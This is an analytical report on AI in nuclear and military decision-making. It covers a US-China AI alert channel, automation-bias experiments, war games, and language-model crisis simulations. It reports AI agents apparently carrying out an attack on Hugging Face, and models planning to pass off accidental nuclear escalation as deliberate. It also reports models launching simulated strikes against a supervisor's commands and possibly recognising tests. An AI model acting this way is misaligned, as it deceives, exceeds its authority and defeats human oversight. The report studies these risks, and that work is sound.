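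By mid-November the governments had published little of this. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two sides had agreed to a direct channel for alerts. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China promised more cooperation on AI in its readout, but neither side announced a major breakthrough.

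Timing could be the main difficulty. A government usually knows when its own forces have launched a missile but may not know what a company's software has done. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack took place on 11–13 July, and it was discovered only on 20 July that the company's own agents had probably carried it out. Nobody could have sent a truthful notice before then. The Norwegian problem could also recur if a company's report reaches a regulator but not the cyber command deciding how to respond.

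Rivals will also find it hard to believe each other's explanations. A state that had ordered a cyberattack could blame a runaway agent, and the victim would need logs or technical details to tell the difference, which are what companies and intelligence agencies least want to share with a rival. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information.

A separate effort covers military encounters. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the US and Chinese armed forces agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) says China's statement on it gave few details. A working group met in Washington on 2–3 November, according to UA.News. Tserkovny's *The US and China Are Preparing a Memorandum to Prevent Military Incidents* (2026), citing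 the South China Morning Post, reports that by 15 November disagreements within the US administration were slowing the talks. Neither government has said whether an incident involving an AI-enabled weapon would go through the military line or the AI channel, which officers would need to know in advance.

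## Experiments and war games with human participants

Unlike case histories and accident reports, experiments can show what people would have done with different advice, because researchers can show many people the same picture and vary only what they hear about it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) did this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* with about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples in China and Russia covered only city dwellers.

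### Advice on identifying an aircraft

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, based on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wingtips and tail. They did five practice rounds and learned after each whether they were right. In the ten test rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. Each participant gave an answer, received advice, and then gave a final answer.

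The advice came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and was right or wrong at random. Participants were told in the instructions that the adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. These variations made eight conditions. In a ninth, the control, participants got no advice and no chance to change their answer.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly measured how often people switched their answer. Participants did so in 23% of the rounds that allowed it. The study also scored each person's background in AI with a short quiz and questions about how much they had heard about AI and their experience with programming and AI products. Horowitz and Kahn expected people with no background to distrust AI, people with a little to trust it too much, and people with a lot to fall in between. They estimated that the chance of switching after AI advice was 20%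 for people with the lowest background scores, 25% at the peak and 16% for those with the highest. They compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

The evidence is stronger for the rise than for the fall. The model's coefficients put the peak at a score of about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, but three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. The 16% figure also seems to be for a score of 1, which nobody reached. At the highest score in the sample, 0.86, the coefficients give about 19%, nearly the same as for people with no background. The unadjusted averages peak earlier, near the mean score of 0.22, so there may be a real decline among better-informed people, but its size is uncertain.

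Switching is also an imperfect measure of automation bias, because it counts people who corrected a mistake together with people who gave up a right answer. Participants showed little skill at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who can't do a task has a good reason to switch when told that a well-tested system gives a different answer.

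Horowitz and Kahn report a more useful result in their appendix, where they count only the AI-prompted switches that either corrected an error or introduced one. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of these switches that were corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. Knowing about AI may therefore help people choose when to take its advice, which matters more for a human check than how often they take it.

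Self-confidence also affected switching. People who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people who got every round right. People switched most often when the adviser was described as a well-tested human analyst, but when testing was described as still under way, they switched more often for an AI than for a human.

### West Point cadets and the public

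Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public is a fair stand-in for military personnel on this task, because junior staff would do it and would have no special insight. Kahn and colleagues tested this in May 2025 by giving the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They emailed 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, offering a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey, conducted in 2022, who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

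The error analysis covers only the five easier rounds with AI advice. In the harder rounds, one feature was completely hidden, so nobody could check the advice against the picture.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 702 | 236 |
| Women | 57% | 28% |
| Science or engineering education | 36% | 59% |
| Average AI background score | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
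| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Rejected correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Adjusted chance of following advice that was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The 9.0% and 3.9% understate how often people followed wrong AI advice, because they are shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The adjusted estimates use only the 870 rounds with wrong advice and complete data, and account for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. By this measure, members of the public followed wrong advice nearly one time in five and cadets about one time in twelve. The 95% confidence intervals, 15.0–21.3% for the public and 4.4–12.1% for the cadets, do not overlap.

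The rejection rates are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice. But they seem to have counted everyone who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice, and some of those people must already have been right. They acknowledge that the measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

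The similar rejection rates could hide a large difference in how often the two groups accepted good advice. If half the advice was correct and people started each round as accurately as they had performed in practice, the public would have started with a wrong answer in about 382 of 796 rounds with correct advice and accepted the correction in 78 of them, or 20%. The cadets would have started with a wrong answer in about 59 of 258 such rounds and accepted the correction in 29, or 49%. Both assumptions are crude, and the percentages would change considerably if either were wrong, so the calculation shows only that such a difference is possible.

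It is also unclear why the cadets followed bad advice less often. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft, and people who can see the right answer need advice less. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap, but five practice rounds measure skill only coarsely. The cadets were volunteers at a selective American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries, and the adjustment does not include nationality.

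The three-year gap between the surveys is another possible explanation, since chatbots spread widely in that time and the cadets may have seen more of their mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task did not change and that the average person still knows little about AI. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans on balance, while the public leaned clearly the other way, but this difference could come from either being at West Point or being surveyed in 2025. Surveying other American students in the same month would have helped to separate the two explanations.

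Another difference concerns the adviser's description. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, and whether it was human or AI made no significant difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the description were accurate, but in the experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. Officers trained in this way would be less cautious about a faulty system if it had been certified, so in a real command the office that tests and certifies software would be part of the safeguard.

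The task also tested only one kind of error, following bad advice. Participants never had to notice that a machine had failed to warn them, which is how an automated system would cause an attack to be missed. None of them had been on shift for hours or had a superior waiting for an answer.

### A faulty adviser in a nuclear crisis

*AI-nuclear integration*, a student's summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes an experiment in which 113 participants read about five crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators. They had one minute and 45 seconds per crisis to estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first. The first four crises were training, and after each one participants learned whether North Korea had launched.

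In the last crisis, the indicators did not look especially alarming. Some participants saw only these indicators. Others also saw an assessment, supposedly from an AI trained on military data, that put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike. During the participants' training, the AI had been reliable throughout for part of this second group, but for the rest it had made one obvious mistake, rating a low-risk crisis as highly dangerous.

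| Experience with the AI | Launched a first strike |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8% |
| Reliable in all four training crises | 31.4% |
| One obvious failure in training | 9.1% |

*Algorithmic Stability*, a report by the Washington research institute CSIS, mentions the fear that defence planners will rely on brittle recommendations from systems they cannot inspect. These participants could see all the evidence behind the recommendation, but nearly a third of those who had learned to trust the AI still launched.

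However, the groups were small. The percentages fit 3 launches among 34 people, 11 among 35 and 4 among 44, so the main result depends on about eight extra launches. An approximate 95% interval for the effect of a reliable-seeming AI runs from 5 to 41 percentage points. No group received the same advice from a human. The student acknowledges that people might have deferred to a credible analyst just as much, and Horowitz and Kahn's results make this quite plausible. Most participants said they had no relevant expertise. About one in eleven of those who received no advice started a nuclear war without strong evidence of an attack, which suggests that some participants did not treat the decision as they would a real one.

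The summary compares the participants' position to Petrov's, but they had far more power than he did. Petrov could send an assessment to his superiors. The participants acted as both analyst and president, and nobody above them could compare the AI's claim with radar data. The experiment therefore measures how an AI adviser might weaken one layer of the chain, but it cannot show how often the whole chain would fail.

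The result for the AI that failed in training is encouraging, because it is easy to show operators a simulated failure. But the AI was also wrong in the final crisis, so participants were right to distrust it. If it had been right while the visible indicators looked harmless, the same training might have led people to dismiss a real attack. The fixes for the Patriot and Vincennes errors conflict in the same way. Participants had also seen the AI fail only minutes earlier, while a real operator might go years without seeing a failure.

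*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) suggests changing what the machine displays. The Soviet system displayed "launch" and "missile strike" to Petrov, although its sensors had measured only a flash. If the screen had read "flash", he would have had to interpret the signal himself, which takes longer but makes it harder to mistake the computer's conclusion for an observation. The paper also notes that no real data exist on what precedes a surprise nuclear attack. Trainers would therefore have to invent the true alarms as well as the false ones, and officers could learn to recognise the trainers' idea of an attack instead of a real one.

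### Threats that a machine would carry out

The experiments so far treat human judgement as protection against a machine's mistakes. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) examine one reason a government might want to remove that protection. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably bring devastating retaliation, and a leader who can still call off the launch has a strong reason to do so. Handing the decision to a computer removes some of the leader's freedom to back down, which could make the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to a game of chicken in which two drivers race towards each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the car.

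The experiment gave British participants a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin would make the final decision to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning system detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirm that Putin has given the order.

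Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an earlier version of their paper, says that about 400 people read each version in the September 2023 survey. For the February 2024 run, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences stating whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because that wording might have exaggerated the contrast. The members of Parliament (MPs) were too few to divide into groups, so each read both versions, in random order.

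| Participants | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO acted | Willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 adults, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower; 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% without automation |
| About 1,060 adults, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No significant difference |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | About 39% in both versions | About 9 points lower with automation |

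In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), an article for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz write that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. That is true of the experiments taken together, but only the 2023 survey found both effects. The MPs backed down without finding the automated threat more credible, so the proposed mechanism, greater credibility, did not appear in the group closest to power.

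Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and may have wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Alternatively, MPs may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for retreating. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right. Answering a survey also differs from making cabinet decisions in a crisis, and a real government would have to decide whether the automated system existed.

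Still, the result suggests that adding human layers has a drawback. The ability to stop a launch guards against false alarms, but it also gives an adversary reason to doubt a threat. A government that relies on nuclear threats could therefore see its own safeguards as a weakness. The same reasoning can support automation for defence. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American advocates of automation, want the United States to build its own version of Russia's Dead Hand, so that an enemy could not hope to prevent retaliation by killing the president. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, the Soviet system looked for radiation, shock waves and pressure changes from a nuclear explosion and checked whether it could still contact the leadership. If it could not, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker, so even this system kept a human in the loop.

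A threat can deter more effectively and still make nuclear use more likely. In an example with partly invented figures, NATO would defy a human-controlled threat 50% of the time and an automated one 41% of the time, a gap like the one among the MPs. If Putin would carry out his threat one time in ten when defied and the machine always would, the chance of nuclear use would be 5% with human control and 41% with automation. The automated threat would have to reduce defiance to 5% to match the risk under human control.

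This leaves out false alarms. The system in the scenario launches on early-warning data, so a false alarm like those of 1980 or 1983 could cause a nuclear strike even if NATO did nothing. Participants in the 2023 survey put the chance of mistaken use more than 13 points higher with automation, but the MPs' estimates showed no significant difference. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automated launch, and they warn that other states may be tempted to adopt it.

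### War games with machines and drones

Surveys give one person one decision at a time. War games add teams and an opponent who responds, so they can show how the other side reacts to a mistake. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) ran a game at RAND, an American research organisation, about a future conflict between forces with AI and autonomous weapons, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to signal resolve, a tactic close to the one Schwartz and Horowitz later studied.

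According to RAND's summary, reprinted in DefenceTalk's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, deterrence used to depend mostly on people understanding other people, but now involves other kinds of understanding too. For example, a commander may have to work out whether a ship turned towards him because its captain meant to threaten him or because its software was avoiding a collision. The summary also suggests studying past accidents in which autonomous systems hit friendly or civilian targets, as the Patriot did.

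The RAND game shows how the speed of machines could cause escalation, but not that machines make escalation more likely. Showing that would require repeated games with similar players, with autonomous forces in some games and not in others. Wong and colleagues recommend playing more scenarios and assessing whether new weapons could cause escalation.

Another RAND project did compare degrees of human control. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game so that players could use remotely operated or fully autonomous combat vehicles in small ground battles. They wanted to know how the vehicles would perform once fighting had started, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a human operator would have prevented the fighting.

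Erik Lin-Greenberg came closer to a controlled test of escalation in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) by running the same crisis with different groups and varying whether the aircraft they lost had a pilot on board. Players tended to respond less forcefully to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. Consistent with this result, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike in June 2019 after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. He said that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

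These drones had human pilots on the ground, so Lin-Greenberg varied who was in danger rather than who made the decision. His games suggest that using aircraft without a crew on board can reduce escalation after a shootdown, even if removing humans from the decision would increase it. The benefit could shrink if the lower risk leads governments to fly more drones near their rivals, causing more incidents. This would be another case of Sagan's overcompensation, which the games could not test for because they began with the shootdown.

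### Reviewers in a chain

None of these experiments and games varied the number of people who reviewed a warning or the order in which they saw it, so they do not test the main predictions about layers of review, including Sagan's about shirking and Sah and Stiglitz's about reviewers who lower their standards. Kahn and colleagues propose laboratory experiments with teams as future work. In a 2026 workshop report for the European Leadership Network, *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, Pogrebna and Paul still describe the effect of new technologies on nuclear decisions as a neglected area of risk.

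The order of information could matter as much as the number of people. In the aircraft task, everyone committed to an answer before seeing any advice, whereas a warning officer often sees the computer's conclusion first. If people anchor on whatever they see first, the aircraft experiments may underestimate how often such an officer would follow a computer's mistaken conclusion. A researcher could test this by showing half the participants the advice before the picture.

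The value of a second reviewer is just as uncertain. If two cadets each followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and judged independently, both would follow it 0.7% of the time. If the second always deferred to the first, the rate would stay at 8.3%. The true rate could lie anywhere between these, and it might depend on whether the second cadet knew the first one's answer or had a different picture of the aircraft. The aircraft task would suit an experiment on this question, since it takes about twelve minutes and the researchers know the right answer to every round. The experiment would also need to include correct warnings, to show how many real attacks the pair would reject.

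## Simulated crises played by language models

War games with human experts are expensive and infrequent, so researchers can rarely replay the same crisis under different sets of rules. With language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, they can replay it as often as their budget allows.

In a typical simulation, the researcher gives a model a prompt that lists the state it leads, that state's goals, the events so far and the available actions, which range from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The model writes out its reasoning and picks an action. A program collects every state's action, works out the effects and adds them to the next turn's prompt. The researcher then scores each action by its place on an escalation ladder, the strategist Herman Kahn's 1960s ranking of steps from mild pressure to all-out nuclear war.

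Such games could help researchers judge an institution in two ways. Researchers can use models as stand-ins for officials, add an institutional layer, and see whether behaviour changes, but the result applies to officials only if they would react as the models do. If a military plans to use a model for decision support, the game tests that component directly, although the result holds only for the model and wording tested.

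### Eight nations over fourteen days

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight fictional nations interacting over 14 days, with the same model playing all eight in each run. Each day a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27. A separate model summarised the consequences. Each run began from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, with ten runs for each combination of model and starting point.

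Rivera and colleagues sorted the actions into six classes of severity, from $x=1$ for de-escalation to $x=6$ for nuclear use, and gave each action a score of $2^x-4$. Starting peace talks scores −2, posturing scores 4 and a nuclear strike scores 60. A nation's daily escalation score is the sum of the scores for its actions that day. The table shows averages for the neutral starting point, with the actions of all eight nations counted together.

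| Model | Escalation score | Violent non-nuclear actions per run | Nuclear actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 11.4 | 1.2 |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 4.4 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 16.3 | 20.4 |

For every model and scenario, the average score was higher at the end than at the start, though most of these increases were not statistically significant. GPT-3.5's score rose the most, from 10.15 to 26.02 in the neutral scenario. That is a rise of 156%, not the 256% that Rivera and colleagues report. In some runs the score jumped by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no pattern that would have predicted the jumps.

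GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. It chose 17 times as many nuclear actions as GPT-3.5 but had a slightly lower escalation score. Its score could be lower because the score adds up everything a nation does, and 15 acts of posturing count as much as one nuclear strike. The count of nuclear actions is therefore more useful than the average score for judging a safeguard against nuclear war.

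The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base suggests that training can remove most of the extreme choices. The comparison is imperfect because Rivera and colleagues had to leave the history of past actions out of GPT-4-Base's prompt to make it fit.

### Models compared with experts

Rivera and colleagues thought that people are more cautious in similar games, but they didn't test people in their own. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same crisis to people and models. Working in 48 teams, 214 national security experts advised a US president during a confrontation near Taiwan between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats. In the first move, they set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they learned that the president had used it regardless of their advice, that it had misfired and that there were Chinese casualties. Three OpenAI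 models received the same briefing and 21 options.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The models were more aggressive than the experts in some ways and less aggressive in others. All three were more likely to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let the AI weapon select targets automatically. The counts probably overstate the agreement, because a comparison with only 48 human teams would miss small differences.

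Lamparth and colleagues also tested something close to a committee by having one model write out a discussion among six team members with different backgrounds before making its choices. The members made short statements and rarely disagreed, which the researchers call "farcical harmony". Telling the model that members must reach agreement through discussion did not fix this. Longer discussions led to more aggressive choices and made passive ones, such as holding fire without the president's approval, less common. Describing every member as a strict pacifist rather than an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference.

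This is weak evidence against real committees, because one model played all six members. Any error in its assumptions would affect every member, as in a common-cause failure. It is better evidence against a substitute for a committee in which a command asks one model to play several reviewers and counts their agreement as confirmation.

Lamparth and colleagues also tested adding the president's priorities to the models' briefing. These were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis, in that order. Although the list included avoiding escalation, it made the models' first move more aggressive. GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels more often, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o became less likely to hold fire unless fired upon. The list had no significant effect on the second move. The models may have been following the order of the priorities, which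 put American lives ahead of restraint.

### Nuclear crises with newer models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026, King's College London) matched GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

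In each turn, a model assesses the situation and forecasts the opponent's next move. It then announces an intention and chooses an action, and the two need not match. Both sides choose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The program ranks the options on a scale from −95 to 1,000, but the models see only descriptions of them. The side with the higher-ranked action gains territory, and a large enough lead ends the game.

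The table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached a given level, counting both sides when a model played itself.

| Level and Payne's name for it | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 and above: nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| 450 and above: tactical use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| 850 and above: strategic threat | 64% | 29% | 36% |
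| 1,000: strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

In Payne's results, both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts, in 95% of games. In 95% of games, at least one side also reached 450 or above, which Payne describes as tactical nuclear use. That range includes threats to attack the enemy's cities, at 850 and 950, so some of these games may not have involved a nuclear strike. But Payne counts only three such threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If that count is complete, nuclear strikes took place in at least 17 of the 21 games, or 81%.

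No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. The mildest option any model chose, returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, made up 6.9% of all choices. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear actions.

The program also creates accidents. When a model chooses a nuclear-level action, the program has a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more extreme, without telling the opponent. Two of the three strategic nuclear wars began this way. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and a series of tactical strikes in the other. Both choices were already extreme, but the last step up was accidental. Payne still describes both as deliberate choices of all-out war in some footnotes. Comparing the order with the action before it takes effect could have caught both errors, but the game has no layer that does this.

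A model could have used its public statement to admit an accident, as a government might use a hotline. The reasoning Payne quotes includes plans to exploit the confusion instead, such as letting the opponent think the escalation was deliberate.

#### The effect of deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two groups.

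| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Median of its highest action in each game | 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) | 900 (between a threat to cities and a final warning) |
| Reached 450 or above | 17% | 100% |
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Claude's record, by contrast, fell from six wins in six games to two in six, while its highest actions stayed around 850. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another, and that safety tests should therefore include time pressure.

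However, Payne's scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming texts, so they do not isolate the effect of the deadline. He told the model in one scenario that failing to strike first meant certain destruction, and in another that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. Payne acknowledges the problem and replies that each model behaved consistently across scenarios. He also reports that GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario in earlier rounds with no enforced deadline. That would be a better comparison, but he does not list this scenario among those used in the nine open-ended games.

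Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would show whether the effect is real. If it is, that would support the advice of Dulac and colleagues to give decision-makers more time, at least where a model makes part of the decision.

### Changing the prompt and the temperature

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) tested whether an ordinary user could make a model less escalatory. It reused Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small, freely available model, and started every run from the neutral situation.

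One change was to the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks the most likely next word. The other change added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 words. One version summarised research on escalation. Two others told the model what to think about privately before acting. One of these told it to think about how to balance its goals against the risk of unwanted reactions, and the other about how to de-escalate.

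| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Reflection on goals and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Reflection on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Telling the model to think about de-escalation worked much better than giving it facts about escalation. Either the lowest temperature or the de-escalation prompt reduced violent actions by more than 80%. Scores still rose during the game, but by the last day they had reached only 6.7 with the lowest temperature and 6.5 with the prompt, compared with 11.1 with neither.

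Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results support the narrower claim that simple changes can make a large difference to one model in one game. They ran each version only ten times, and they report statistical significance for the temperature effect and the de-escalation prompt but not for the other two prompts. Nuclear actions fell to zero with the de-escalation prompt, but the unchanged model had averaged only 0.08 per nation, or about six across all ten runs. If most of those came from one or two runs, the drop could be due to chance.

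They chose Mistral-7B as a hard test because they expected a small model with little safety training to escalate faster than the models in the original study. But its starting score was 6.37, well below GPT-4's 9.8 and GPT-3.5's 20.9 in the same scenario, so it is unclear whether the changes would work on a model that escalates more.

Lowering the temperature is also a limited safeguard. It removes rare, extreme choices, but if a model's most likely choice is an attack, it makes an attack even more likely. Elbaum and Panter cite a study in which Jensen and colleagues set the temperature of seven models to zero and still found large differences in how often the models escalated.

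More seriously, the study measures unnecessary escalation but not failure to respond to a real attack. Nobody attacks at the start of the neutral scenario, and Elbaum and Panter say that the game cannot measure whether the nations achieve their goals. A prompt that makes a model less willing to use force should reduce its responses to false alarms, but it may also reduce its responses to real attacks, as an extra check in series can. Running the invasion scenario with the same prompts and scoring whether the victim defends itself would measure this effect.

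None of these changes adds an independent check, because the same model reflects and then acts. Adding a de-escalation prompt is more like giving an officer a standing instruction than bringing in a second officer.

### Objections to the method

Critics often complain that the games reward escalation. Payne's game does, because the more extreme action wins territory, and a side can win by launching an all-out nuclear attack unless its opponent does the same in that turn. Payne describes the victory conditions as deliberately artificial. The scoring did not dictate every choice, since GPT-5.2 kept choosing restraint in the open-ended games while it was losing. But the absence of concessions is less surprising in a game where conceding brings defeat closer.

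The complaint is weaker against Rivera and colleagues. Their game has no winner, and disarmament improves a nation's political stability and its influence abroad. All the models still tended to build up their armed forces. Rivera and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned this from writing on international relations, which covers how states escalate more than how they de-escalate, but they have not tested that explanation.

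Wording is a bigger problem. In Payne's scenarios, leaders read that backing down will bring a cascade of defections or challenges, and some of the nations in the eight-nation game have goals that conflict from the start. Payne answers that every model read the same texts and played both sides, yet the three behaved very differently. This shows that the choice of model matters, but it doesn't rule out an effect of wording. Elbaum and Panter's results strongly support the objection, because if fewer than 50 words can cut the escalation score by more than half, other words could presumably raise it. A figure such as 95% therefore applies to particular models and prompts, and is weak evidence of how often a model would recommend nuclear use in a real command centre.

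Models may also behave differently because they can tell that they are in a game. Rivera and colleagues tried to avoid this by telling the models that their actions would have real consequences and never mentioning a simulation, but naming the nations after colours was an obvious clue. Lamparth and colleagues stressed to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the players were only role-playing, and the results did not change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about those two old models. Newer models may recognise a test more easily, and Payne expected even the ones he used to be superseded soon. Human players also know that the crisis isn't real, but researchers can at least ask them afterwards how seriously they took the game.

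Payne argues that the games matter even though nobody proposes to let a language model make nuclear decisions, because models are entering intelligence analysis and decision support, where their assessments could influence people. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) distinguishes three roles: a chatbot that advises commanders, a system that proposes courses of action but cannot carry them out, and an agent that can act by itself. In its 90 simulated conflicts, Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per run, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The choice of model therefore partly determines which options a commander sees, even when the model only advises.

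Rivera and colleagues also expect models that only advise to be safer than models that act on their own, but warn that busy officials might start approving a model's proposals with little thought. The chance that a bad recommendation leads to action equals the chance that the model makes it times the chance that a person then accepts it. The games estimate only the first chance. The second depends on automation bias and on whether the person has information from sources other than the model.

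In the games of Rivera and colleagues, Payne, and Elbaum and Panter, the models' choices take effect without anyone's approval, so the results describe a chain of command with no human after the machine. A study by Xu and colleagues provides some evidence on the effect of a human superior. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that models in that study sometimes launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. A command that a model can ignore gives no more protection than the rule the Iranian operator broke when he fired at flight 752.

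## Rules that require a human decision, and AI-assisted command today

Governments have responded to the prospect of AI in military command mainly by promising that a person will decide whether to use force. The promises cover different parts of the chain from sensor to weapon, and few are legally binding.

The broadest American promise of human control over nuclear weapons is in the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former officials, quotes it as keeping "a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. The word "informing" means the promise also covers the people who assess a warning. One of the officials, Chris McGuire, recalls suggesting such a commitment in 2021. Pentagon colleagues found the idea odd, and he thinks it got into the review almost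 because they had bigger concerns. It therefore seems unlikely that anyone first worked out which actions were "critical". In 2025 the participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop knew of no agreed US guidance for judging proposals to add AI to nuclear command.

Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower statement in Lima on 16 November 2024. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) quotes them as affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers the leader's decision but nothing before it. Pranay Vaddi, the other official in the ChinaTalk interview, would not call it an agreement, only the same sentence in two governments' accounts of a meeting. He also expects hard questions about what follows the decision. A president might approve one attack option, and autonomous weapons would then hit its targets without further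 approval, though no US nuclear delivery system works that way today.

Britain and France joined the United States in a similar promise in 2022, although Shanahan notes that their joint paper does not mention AI. He adds that the State Department drafted a passage on human control of nuclear weapons for its declaration on military AI, then published the declaration without it. Of the five major nuclear powers, only Russia has made no such statement. India told the UN in October 2026 that the decision "should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

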